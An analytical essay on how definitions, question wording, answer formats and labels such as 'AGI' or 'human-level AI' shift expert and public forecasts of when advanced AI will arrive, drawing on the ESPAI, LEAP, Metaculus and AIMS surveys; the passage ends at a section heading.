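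Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave the earliest date of all, 2026. Zhang and Dafoe's 2017 pilot is weaker evidence against a definition effect than it first appears, because it did not really use the researchers' definition. Its printed wording describes computers that can "operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is far easier than the researchers' milestone of outdoing human workers at every task. The pilot's median respondent gave a 44% chance within ten years, compared with 54% in the main survey. Since neither sample judged the researchers' milestone, the pilot can't show how the public would have responded to it.

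Dates given in 2019 also differ from those given in 2026 partly because the earlier respondents had seen much less capable AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less.

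### Asking the same people about several thresholds

The best way to measure the effect of strictness is to hold the year and the respondents constant. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, where 164 attendees completed their survey. They avoided the term "AGI" and all its near-synonyms. Instead, they asked when it would be feasible for AI to do a given percentage of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay, at least as well as a typical human. They asked about many AI systems working collectively and about a single, broadly capable system. These are the median numbers of years until a 50% chance:

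| Share of human tasks | Many systems collectively | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

For systems working collectively, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% of tasks added 15 years to the forecast, or less than five months per percentage point. Raising it from 90% to 99% added 25 years, or almost three years per point. Respondents evidently expected the last tasks to be by far the hardest to automate. If they were right, a vague word near the top of the scale can cover thresholds that differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about "almost all" tasks, which one respondent could reasonably read as 90% and another as 99%.

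Requiring a single system mattered less, adding 7.5 years at the 90% level and nothing to the median at the 99% level. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, the forecast for a single system was about six years later at the 99% level.

The medians probably slightly understate the gap between 90% and 99% of tasks, because they leave out more of the people who thought 99% was impossible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and excluded it. Fifteen people gave such answers for 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90% of tasks done collectively and eight for 90% done by one system.

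A more serious problem is that each respondent saw all the thresholds, in ascending order. AI can't reach 99% of tasks before it reaches 90%, so nobody could give an earlier date for 99% without contradicting themselves. Someone who had just answered "25 years" might then have doubled the number only because the next milestone was harder. The medians of 10, 25 and 50 are consistent with this, though forecasters tend to give round numbers anyway. A split-ballot experiment would avoid the problem by showing each respondent only one threshold. It would also be a better guide to real polls, which rarely show respondents several thresholds.

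Even in this survey, the choice of respondents mattered about as much as the definition. Attendees of one of the three conferences, which was devoted to human-level AI, gave earlier dates for all five milestones. If the regression behind this finding used natural logarithms, as is usual, they expected the 90% and 99% milestones in roughly half as many years as otherwise similar attendees of the other two conferences. Lowering the requirement from 99% to 90% of tasks also halved the forecast number of years.

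Zhang and Dafoe also argued that the gap between the public and the researchers was too large for the definitions to explain. The gap was 35 years, but raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks moved the conference attendees' answers by 25 years. Walsh's survey supports their argument, however, because it found a gap of more than 20 years between experts and readers. Differences in both the definitions and the respondents probably contributed to the 35-year gap.

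Two older surveys also asked the same people about several levels of ability. Müller and Bostrom summarise one from a 2009 conference on AGI, where the median dates from 21 participants were 2030 for AI that passes a third-grade school exam, 2040 for AI that passes a Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human) and 2045 for AI that does Nobel-level research. The first and last of these dates are only 15 years apart. The respondents were few and all came from one enthusiastic community, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

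Müller and Bostrom's survey comes closer to isolating the effect of the human standard. It asked how soon after HLMI machine intelligence would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The share of work is still "most professions", but the AI must now far exceed the best person instead of matching a typical one. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30, which puts the 50% point somewhere between two and 30 years. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median chance within 30 years was 50%, so for many of them the higher standard meant a delay of about three decades.

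### Two definitions in one survey

Zhang and colleagues used two definitions in 2019, but this was not a split-ballot experiment, because the definition people saw depended on whether they had answered ESPAI in 2016. New respondents forecast a milestone set at more than 90% of tasks, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2060. For comparability, Zhang and colleagues asked the 49 people who had answered in 2016 about ESPAI's original milestone again, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2076.

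The stricter definition came with a date 16 years later, but part of the gap comes from who answered. In 2016, when everyone judged the same definition, these 49 people gave a date of 2062, compared with 2058 for the full sample, calculated the same way. One likely reason for the difference is that people who had been undergraduates in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were less likely to respond again. Subtracting those four years leaves about 12 years attributable to the definition. With only 49 people, that figure is very uncertain, and the group's own move from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

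A change of definition can also hide a change of opinion, as may have happened in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues compared the 2058 forecast from 2016 with the 2060 forecast from their new respondents and concluded that researchers' views had been stable. But the new respondents were judging an easier milestone, so their date should have been earlier if nothing else had changed. Researchers may have become more pessimistic about HLMI while the easier definition made the date earlier by about the same amount. The small panel's later date fits this explanation, but the earlier dates for most of the narrower milestones fit it badly. Keeping the definition unchanged between surveys avoids this ambiguity.

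### Two questions on a forecasting site

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions that differ in strictness. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has the easier target. According to The Decoder, a single system must be able to explain how it works and complete tasks such as solving the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from an image and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

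Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder target, which a single system must meet in full. The Longterm Wiki lists four requirements: a difficult Turing test, high scores on a broad exam of academic knowledge, 90% first-attempt accuracy on a set of programming problems, and the robotic skills to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. According to the copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market, the Turing test lasts two hours and may include images and audio.

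In October 2026, both Metaculus questions were still open. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, from roughly 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the general one, from roughly 1,900. The median for the stricter question was about three years and two months later. A year earlier, the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033, more than five and a half years apart.

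The gap shrank although the criteria stayed the same. How many years a stricter definition adds depends on how fast people expect AI to progress. People who expect rapid progress think AI will pass both thresholds soon, so the dates they give are close together. The 25 extra years that researchers gave for 99% of tasks in 2018 may therefore be far too many for a survey in 2026.

The median forecast for one system can also change over time by more than the gap between the forecasts for the two systems. For the general system, the median was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025, and it later moved back to November 2030. The Decoder reported an even larger shift for the weakly general system, from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year.

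Forecasters can choose to answer only one of the questions, so the two groups may differ. The targets also differ in several ways, and we can't tell from the medians how much of the delay is due to the model car and how much to the harder conversation test. Both questions also require somebody to test the system and announce the result. If no laboratory tests its best model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the question could stay open long after a model that could pass exists.

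### The LEAP definition

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition is strict about quality, since the AI must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. But the AI may fail at a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost more than a person. The AI is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if AI helps them get better at their jobs.

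The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 50% year, 2050, is not directly comparable with most of the other dates in the table, because it is conditional on the event happening before 2100. Multiplying that 50% by the 80% chance that the event happens before 2100 gives an overall chance of only 40% by 2050. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is midway between 50% and 75%, so if the probability rises steadily between the experts' years for those two figures, it reaches 62.5% around 2057 or 2058. The adjustment moves the experts' date seven or eight years later without any change in what they believe,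 though it is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

A footnote in the institute's post gives a second definition of AGI: a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This sets a higher standard of performance, since an AI that beat nine professionals out of ten could still lose to the best one. But it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. The post says that the 80% forecast was made "according to" the longer definition, so panelists probably saw that one. If they saw the footnote's version instead, the 2050 forecast is for a different milestone. The post doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about major risks from AI, and the institute's summary of it gives no new date for AGI.

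In its eighth wave, LEAP also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, a much narrower milestone than AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, about two decades before their date for AGI. The general public's median was 2037, so the public expected slower progress than the experts on this question, the reverse of what Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018. The milestone is far more concrete than "almost all tasks", but eight years had also passed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the wording.

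### When abilities are uneven

Sometimes neither of two definitions is stricter overall. Suppose the economy consists of 1,000 paid tasks, 700 non-physical and 300 physical. An "office specialist" AI beats the 90th-percentile professional at 680 of the non-physical tasks but can do only 90 of the physical ones. An "all-rounder" AI beats the median paid worker at 950 of the 1,000 tasks but never beats the 90th-percentile professional. Both are on sale and cost less than human workers.

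| Definition | Office specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of all tasks | No (77%) | Yes (95%) |
| LEAP: better than the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes (97% overall), if its failures are spread out | No |
| ESPAI: better than human workers at every task | No | No |

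ESPAI's definition is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues used, because any AI that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Neither LEAP's definition nor theirs is stricter than the other in this sense. A forecaster who expects an AI specialized in office work in 2030 and an all-round AI in 2045 should answer 2030 for LEAP's definition, even though it sets a higher human standard.

Whether the office specialist meets LEAP's definition also depends on how its 20 non-physical failures are distributed across occupations. If they are scattered across many occupations, it can stay above 90% in each. But suppose the work of air traffic controllers consists of 100 non-physical tasks, and all 20 failures are among them. The AI then does only 80% of that occupation's tasks and doesn't meet the definition, although it does 97% of non-physical tasks overall.

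## Why do experts give such different dates for similar milestones?

ESPAI respondents expect full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation, decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines could do every task. Taken literally, FAOL is no stricter than HLMI, so a stricter definition can't explain the gap. Researchers also give different dates for the same milestone depending on whether they have to supply a year or a probability.

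### Two questions about all human work

AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents the HLMI question and others the FAOL question, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question included the conditions described earlier about human advantages, feasibility rather than adoption, and undisrupted science.

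The FAOL group had more steps to complete. They first read a definition of a single "fully automatable" occupation, with the same instructions about human advantages and feasibility. They then gave forecasts for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for one they named themselves as likely to be among the last to become automatable. Their final forecast was for FAOL, the point at which it would be possible to build machines that outdo people in every occupation and cost less.

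The two questions produced very different dates in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare:

| Survey | HLMI: 50% chance by | FAOL: 50% chance by | Gap | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259 / 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461 / 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714 / 774 |

These dates record what researchers believed when they answered, which for the last row was October 2023.

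Each date comes from several steps of statistical processing, but the gap is just as clear in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates those answers for 2023. Among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

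The gap is much smaller at the early end, at ten years. The 2023 forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. The later dates diverge so much partly because the FAOL group was deeply split. When Adamczewski plotted their chances of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The 2116 date is therefore the point where the average of the two camps' forecasts passes 50%, not a date most researchers had in mind.

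The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts exceeded 60 years in three separate surveys, so chance is a poor explanation for it, although Grace and colleagues report no test of the gap itself. Their significance test for FAOL (p = .0052) concerns the change in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. They applied Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme values, to answers from respondents who had to supply years. The FAOL estimate fell by about 38 years, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years.

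The gap also appears among researchers with very different outlooks. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected them in 74 and 169 years. In both groups, asking about occupations instead of tasks added more than 70 years to the forecast.

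### Which milestone should come first?

A nurse's job includes taking blood, updating records and deciding when to call a doctor. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, along with the tasks in any other occupation. On this reading, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) guarantees full automation of labor (FAOL), so FAOL can't come later.

The wording of the FAOL question supports this reading. AI Impacts called an occupation "the task", which would make every occupation one of the tasks HLMI covers. The FAOL definition is also slightly more lenient, because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built", while HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" the work. If the wording affects which milestone comes first, it should make FAOL earlier.

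Someone could consistently put FAOL later than HLMI if they read "task" as a short, separate piece of work. Machines might beat nurses at each procedure and still fail to get through a night shift, with its interruptions and half-finished jobs. But running a ward for a night is also a task in ordinary English, and the HLMI definition covers every task. Even on the narrow reading, a 69-year gap would mean that machines still can't combine tasks decades after mastering each one.

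Forecasts for individual milestones suggest that respondents weren't comparing "every task" with the hardest tasks they could think of. In 2023, the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, reached 50% after 27 years. For every task, it reached 50% after 24. Machines can't master every task before they master one of them. The three-year difference is small, and only around 250 people judged each individual task, so it could be chance. (AI systems have since solved famous mathematical problems, decades ahead of that forecast.)

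Much of the gap between the dates for all tasks and for all occupations appears even when respondents consider just one difficult job. In 2023, they gave later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI. In 2016, estimates for AI researchers ranged from 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America, compared with 45 years for every task.

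### Could expected disruption explain the gap?

Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars, bans on AI or economic collapse, any of which might delay automation.

For disruption alone to explain the gap between the answers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), researchers would have to think a major disruption roughly 93% likely within 20 years. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that a major disruption would rule it out. The chance of FAOL within 20 years would then equal the chance of HLMI if there is no disruption, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disruption. The median answers were 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI, so the chance of avoiding disruption would be 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%.

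Using average answers (12% for FAOL and 35% for HLMI) instead of medians lowers the implied chance of disruption to about 65%, which still seems far too high. If a disruption might only delay automation, both estimates would be higher. The missing assumption may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### The effect of thinking about particular jobs

The FAOL group considered several occupations before answering, while the HLMI group was asked about "every task" right away. Earlier questions can change later answers, as the questions about inflation did in the experiment on the Monetary Control Bill.

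In ESPAI, answers to the earlier occupation questions also set a minimum for the FAOL answer. If a respondent names judge as one of the last occupations to become automatable and gives it 80 years, she can't then give FAOL 40 years without contradicting herself. A respondent in the HLMI group hasn't given such an estimate and may never think of judges.

Research on probability judgments suggests a second way the list of jobs could matter. In the 1990s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. For example, the chances people give for dying of heart disease, of cancer and of other natural causes typically add up to more than the chance they give for dying of "natural causes". Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they overlook when they read the general description.

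ESPAI contains a similar result. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It asked another group for the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet the median was 10% for losing control and 5% for AI advances in general. The 2022 survey had the same medians.

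For FAOL, naming individual occupations should lower the probability people give, because FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable. Someone who has just thought about difficult jobs, such as those of surgeons, AI researchers and judges, will find it easier to imagine an exception, and so will give full automation a smaller chance by any given year.

This explanation predicts the right direction, and it fits the late dates for surgeon, AI researcher and the mathematics forecast, which concerns a task and not an occupation. In all three cases, respondents gave a concrete, difficult example a later date than the abstract "every task". The evidence is indirect, however, because Grace and colleagues always asked about the specific jobs before FAOL and never before HLMI.

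Examples don't always change answers. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of it, about bias in AI models. The extra example made no significant difference (p = .564).

### Physical work and adoption

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested two possible misreadings, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents might think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They might also think full automation of labor (FAOL) requires employers to adopt the machines. Neither possibility appears in the 2025 journal version.

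There is a little support for the idea that readers overlook physical tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi felt the need to stress that HLMI covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. But researchers don't seem to have considered physical work the hardest. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, and expected it to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets within ten. Among individual tasks, they gave the latest dates for mathematics.

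The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated also suggest that they didn't see dexterity as the main obstacle. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences, with 77. Healthcare practitioners, whose work is often physical, came third with 56. If respondents had been thinking mainly of dexterity, they should have named plumbers and carpenters more often.

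The adoption explanation is more promising. Hospitals might take decades to accept robot surgeons that already outperform people, so a respondent thinking about adoption could reasonably give a much later date. The order of the questions also makes this mistake easy. Respondents were told to think about feasibility in the definition of a single automatable occupation. By the time they reached the FAOL question, they had given forecasts for five occupations, and AI Impacts' text of that question doesn't repeat the instruction.

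Even people who write about the survey make the mistake. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". AI Impacts told respondents the opposite. If analysts can misread the milestone this way, a researcher hurrying through a 16-minute survey can too.

Expected delays in adoption don't fully explain the different dates. AI companies would have strong reasons to use an automated AI researcher as soon as one existed, and neither patients nor hospital regulators could delay them. Yet respondents in 2023 gave a later date for automating AI researchers than for automating surgeons. They may have thought research was the harder job, which is a belief about what machines can do rather than how quickly employers will use them.

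AI Impacts also estimated the timing of human-level AI in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If a respondent thought their area had covered half the distance in ten years, a straight-line projection put the whole distance at 20 years. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, but it doesn't show that the HLMI date was more accurate, because a single area, such as speech recognition, can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

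### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Because the two questions differ in several ways at once, a better experiment would vary four features independently:

- whether the milestone refers to tasks or occupations
- whether respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption
- whether they first give dates for specific difficult examples
- whether the reminder about feasibility appears directly beside the final question.

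This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. ESPAI collected 2,488 answers to its two questions in 2023. A survey of that size would have only about 155 answers per version, but each comparison would use the whole sample. To measure the effect of the reminder, for instance, researchers would compare the 1,244 people who saw it with the 1,244 who didn't.

If the examples cause the gap, asking the HLMI group about surgery and mathematical research first should move their date towards the FAOL date. If people are thinking about adoption, the reminder should bring the FAOL date forward. If the gap remained under every combination, that would suggest that researchers really see automating occupations as a different achievement from automating tasks.

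The survey could end by asking respondents whether they had counted physical work, such as plumbing, and whether machines could be better and cheaper at every task while some occupation still wasn't automatable. Among respondents who think that's impossible, any remaining gap between the dates for the two milestones is a framing effect, because for them reaching the first milestone would mean reaching the second. Among those who think it's possible, at least part of the gap may arise because the two milestones mean different things to them.

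Without such an experiment, researchers can't tell how much of the 69-year gap comes from each effect. Concrete examples are the best-supported explanation because respondents gave late dates for single occupations, and adoption probably adds to the gap. Either explanation would mean that some respondents didn't answer the question as written, because one group overlooked hard tasks or the other ignored an instruction.

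### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI's other large wording effect, between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, is easier to classify because both formats defined HLMI the same way. Each respondent saw one format throughout. For HLMI, the fixed-years questions asked about 10, 20 and 40 years.

Both formats ask about the same belief, namely how the chance of HLMI rises over time. Fixed-probabilities questions give respondents a probability and ask for the year when HLMI becomes that likely, while fixed-years questions give them a year and ask for the probability. Someone with a settled belief would give consistent answers in both formats.

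AI Impacts turns a respondent's answers into a curve using a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Its shape parameter determines how the probability is spread, and its scale parameter stretches the curve along the time axis. For example, an invented respondent who gives the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions would put the chance of HLMI at 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years closely matches these answers, giving 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50.

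The curve also shows what this respondent should have said in the other format:

| Chance of HLMI within | Implied by the invented respondent's curve | Median answer in the fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

People who answered in the fixed-years format gave much lower probabilities at every point. Their median probability reached 50% at 40 years, compared with 20 years in the other group. The combined forecasts of Grace and colleagues show the same doubling, from 17 to 34 years.

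The effect also appears for milestones other than HLMI and for nearer events. Adamczewski found that the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance that retail salespeople would be automated by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by then.

One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format implies eventual success by asking when the chance will reach, for example, 90%. A doubtful respondent has to type "never" or an enormous number, whereas in the fixed-years format they can enter a low percentage for each date. The answers about FAOL, which attracts more doubt, fit this idea. The median fixed-probabilities respondent put the 50% point at 70 years, but the median fixed-years respondent gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. Still, nobody has shown that this is the cause.

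Some respondents also found the questions confusing. In 2023, 206 people gave a milestone a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Others typed a calendar year where the survey wanted a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed the impossible answers and corrected the obvious mistakes.

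The format matters less for measuring change. Even the longer of the two HLMI estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both formats. Researchers therefore expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2022, whichever format is better.

### How individual curves become one date

Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2100 and another gives 10%, the combined forecast for 2100 is 50%, even though neither researcher thinks the chance is close to 50%.

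Averaging also lets people who think a milestone may never happen lower the combined probability, even for distant dates. In the 2023 data, an answer of "never" counts as 100 million years, so the curve for anyone who gave that answer stays near zero for any date of interest. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the average FAOL curve reaches 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That late date mostly reflects how many respondents doubted that FAOL would ever arrive.

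The choice of curve matters less. A gamma distribution can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so it sometimes distorts a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that match all three answers exactly, and the combined forecasts barely changed. The curve fitting therefore did not cause the gaps between tasks and occupations or between the two formats.

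### Percentages or odds

The most extreme effect of an answer format comes from a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates in different ways about the risk of human extinction from AI. In one version, people answered with odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, and saw example odds for other unlikely events. Their estimates were much lower. Grace and colleagues report that answers to different versions differed by a factor of almost a million, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

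On a percentage scale, 1% can look like the smallest sensible answer, so people may use it for anything that seems very unlikely. Odds make it easy to express much smaller chances, and the examples show what such chances mean. The version with odds and examples changed both the format and the information, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' mathematical training might make them less susceptible. They also point out that the respondents who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. This is weak reassurance, since people who already worry about AI may think about it most.

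For questions about AGI, the choice between odds and percentages should matter mainly when the chances are tiny. A researcher who thinks HLMI is about 50% likely within 20 years can say so easily in either format. But the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%, which could mean one in 300, one in a million or impossible. Sceptical respondents could give similarly ambiguous answers to a poll that asks whether AGI will arrive by the end of next year.

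### One forecast or two?

Adamczewski argues that AI Impacts should publish a single forecast for HLMI and FAOL, because the two questions are so similar and because readers will otherwise pick the date they prefer. He pooled the 2023 answers, gave the two questions equal weight and used the median of the individual curves instead of the average. The result was a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

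He was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and he had very little confidence that the median was better than the average, although that choice changes the numbers a lot. His best argument is that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to averaging over wording effects should object to that too.

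But the two formats definitely concern the same milestone, while the questions about tasks and occupations may not. If half the FAOL group was thinking about adoption, the pooled date mixes forecasts of what machines will be able to do with forecasts of what employers will do with them. Publishing both dates with their definitions is less convenient, but it lets readers see the disagreement. Adamczewski's other suggestion, to report a range such as 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year, would improve either approach.

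His worry about selective reporting has some support. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven articles are a very small sample, but news coverage could easily follow the same pattern. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in a headline that AI had a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. A headline about a 50% chance of automating all jobs in 93 years would have been just as accurate about the survey but would have left a very different impression.

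The 2023 dates have also stayed in circulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey, although AI Impacts had run ESPAI again in 2024. AI Impacts summed up the 2024 answers in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

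## Do the label and the system named change the answer?

In a 2023 survey, American adults expected "artificial general intelligence" in two years and "human-level AI" in five, although researchers often use the two terms for much the same thing. Naming a product can also change the result. In the same survey, 20% of people said that some existing AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, while 10% said so of ChatGPT. These two differences need separate explanations because the two labels might be synonyms, whereas "some existing AI" plainly covers more than ChatGPT.

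### Forecasts under three labels

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) since 2021. In 2023 it added a one-off supplement about AI safety, which 1,099 US adults completed between May and July. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, list its questions. Three of them began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and asked when the first AI of a certain kind would be created. Only the name of the AI differed. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* gives the median answers:

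| Name in the question | Median number of years |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | 2 |
| Human-level AI | 5 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 5 |

The supplement did not define these three terms for respondents because Pauketat and colleagues wanted to capture how people respond to the terms themselves. It did define "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience".

Respondents gave a number of years, and the medians leave out anyone who thought the AI would never exist. For a similar question about sentient AI in the main 2023 survey, people typed 0 if they thought it already existed and -1 if they thought it never would (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). This format is awkward because someone who thought sentient AI had arrived a year earlier might type -1 and be counted as saying "never". In 2021 the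 two codes were reversed.

A median also gives little information about how many people think AGI is already here. The median for AGI could be two years whether 5% or 45% of respondents thought so. In a poll by the company Public First, 28% of respondents believed that "human level artificial general intelligence (AGI)" had already happened. That question combines two of the AIMS labels, so we can't tell which of them people were responding to.

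Every respondent in the supplement forecast all three kinds of AI, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. People who see several terms in one survey tend to assume the terms mean different things, which could have widened the gap between the forecasts for AGI and human-level AI. The same assumption should have separated the forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence, but their medians are equal.

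An earlier question may have influenced how respondents understood "AGI". Before making their forecasts, respondents to the supplement said whether they supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 63% did. The phrase implies that some AGI is not smarter than humans. Someone unfamiliar with the term could reasonably conclude that AGI is a fairly modest achievement and expect it soon, much as people used the questions about inflation to guess what the Monetary Control Bill was.

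### What people may hear in "general"

To an AI researcher, "general" means that a system can deal with a very wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. In everyday English the word often suggests breadth without great skill. People with good general knowledge, for example, needn't be experts in anything. By mid-2023 ChatGPT would write a poem, explain a tax form or suggest a recipe, though it often made mistakes. A respondent could easily have thought it was almost "general" already but still far less able than a capable person.

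Some people may also have read "artificial general intelligence" as "artificial intelligence in general", which had existed for decades. Others may have missed the word "general". "Human-level AI" is harder to misread in these ways because it names the standard the AI has to reach.

Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* takes the medians more literally, as showing that the typical American expects AI to become general first and to reach human-level and then superhuman ability shortly afterwards. That forecast is coherent, but AIMS didn't ask people what they thought the terms meant, so the medians don't show whether respondents had a considered view about stages of progress or read "general" loosely. Researchers could find out by asking some respondents to explain each term in their own words.

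The order of the labels can also reverse when they are defined. The same Sentience Institute article compares the public's answers with forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus in December 2023. Forecasters there saw a milestone resembling human-level AI as the easiest to reach, followed by AGI and then superintelligence. They gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity before 2040", but that question required only that a machine pass a conversation test with three human judges. The AGI question set a much harder standard, and its forecast was August 2032.

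The site's forecasts even appeared to put superintelligence before AGI. Forecasters expected a "weak" form of AGI in October 2026 and, on a question about how long superintelligence would take to follow it, they expected about two years. That would put superintelligence nearly four years before their date for AGI. These answers seem contradictory to a reader who sees only the names, but forecasters who read the rules could give all of them consistently.

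### Why human-level AI and superintelligence share a median

Superintelligence normally means AI far better than the best humans, so it can't arrive before human-level AI. It could arrive very soon after, for example if human-level AI quickly improved its own design. Some respondents may have had this in mind, but the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed were less certain of a quick transition.

The simpler explanation is that many people did not distinguish sharply between the two. In the main 2023 survey, a separate sample also gave a median of five years for sentient AI. Matching human ability, far exceeding it and being able to suffer are very different things, so three medians of five years look more like a general sense of "fairly soon" than three separate forecasts. Five is also a convenient round number for a guess.

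However, the medians can be equal even when respondents distinguish between human-level AI and superintelligence, because each median excludes the people who answered "never" to that question. Suppose that, out of 100 respondents, 10 say human-level AI will never exist and 30 say superintelligence never will. If the median among the rest is five years for both questions, then 45 people (half of 90) expect human-level AI within about five years, but only 35 (half of 70) expect superintelligence in that time.

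The AIMS results are therefore evidence that "artificial general intelligence" sounds closer in time than "human-level AI". They are weaker evidence that people treat "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" as the same thing.

### Experiments with other words for AI

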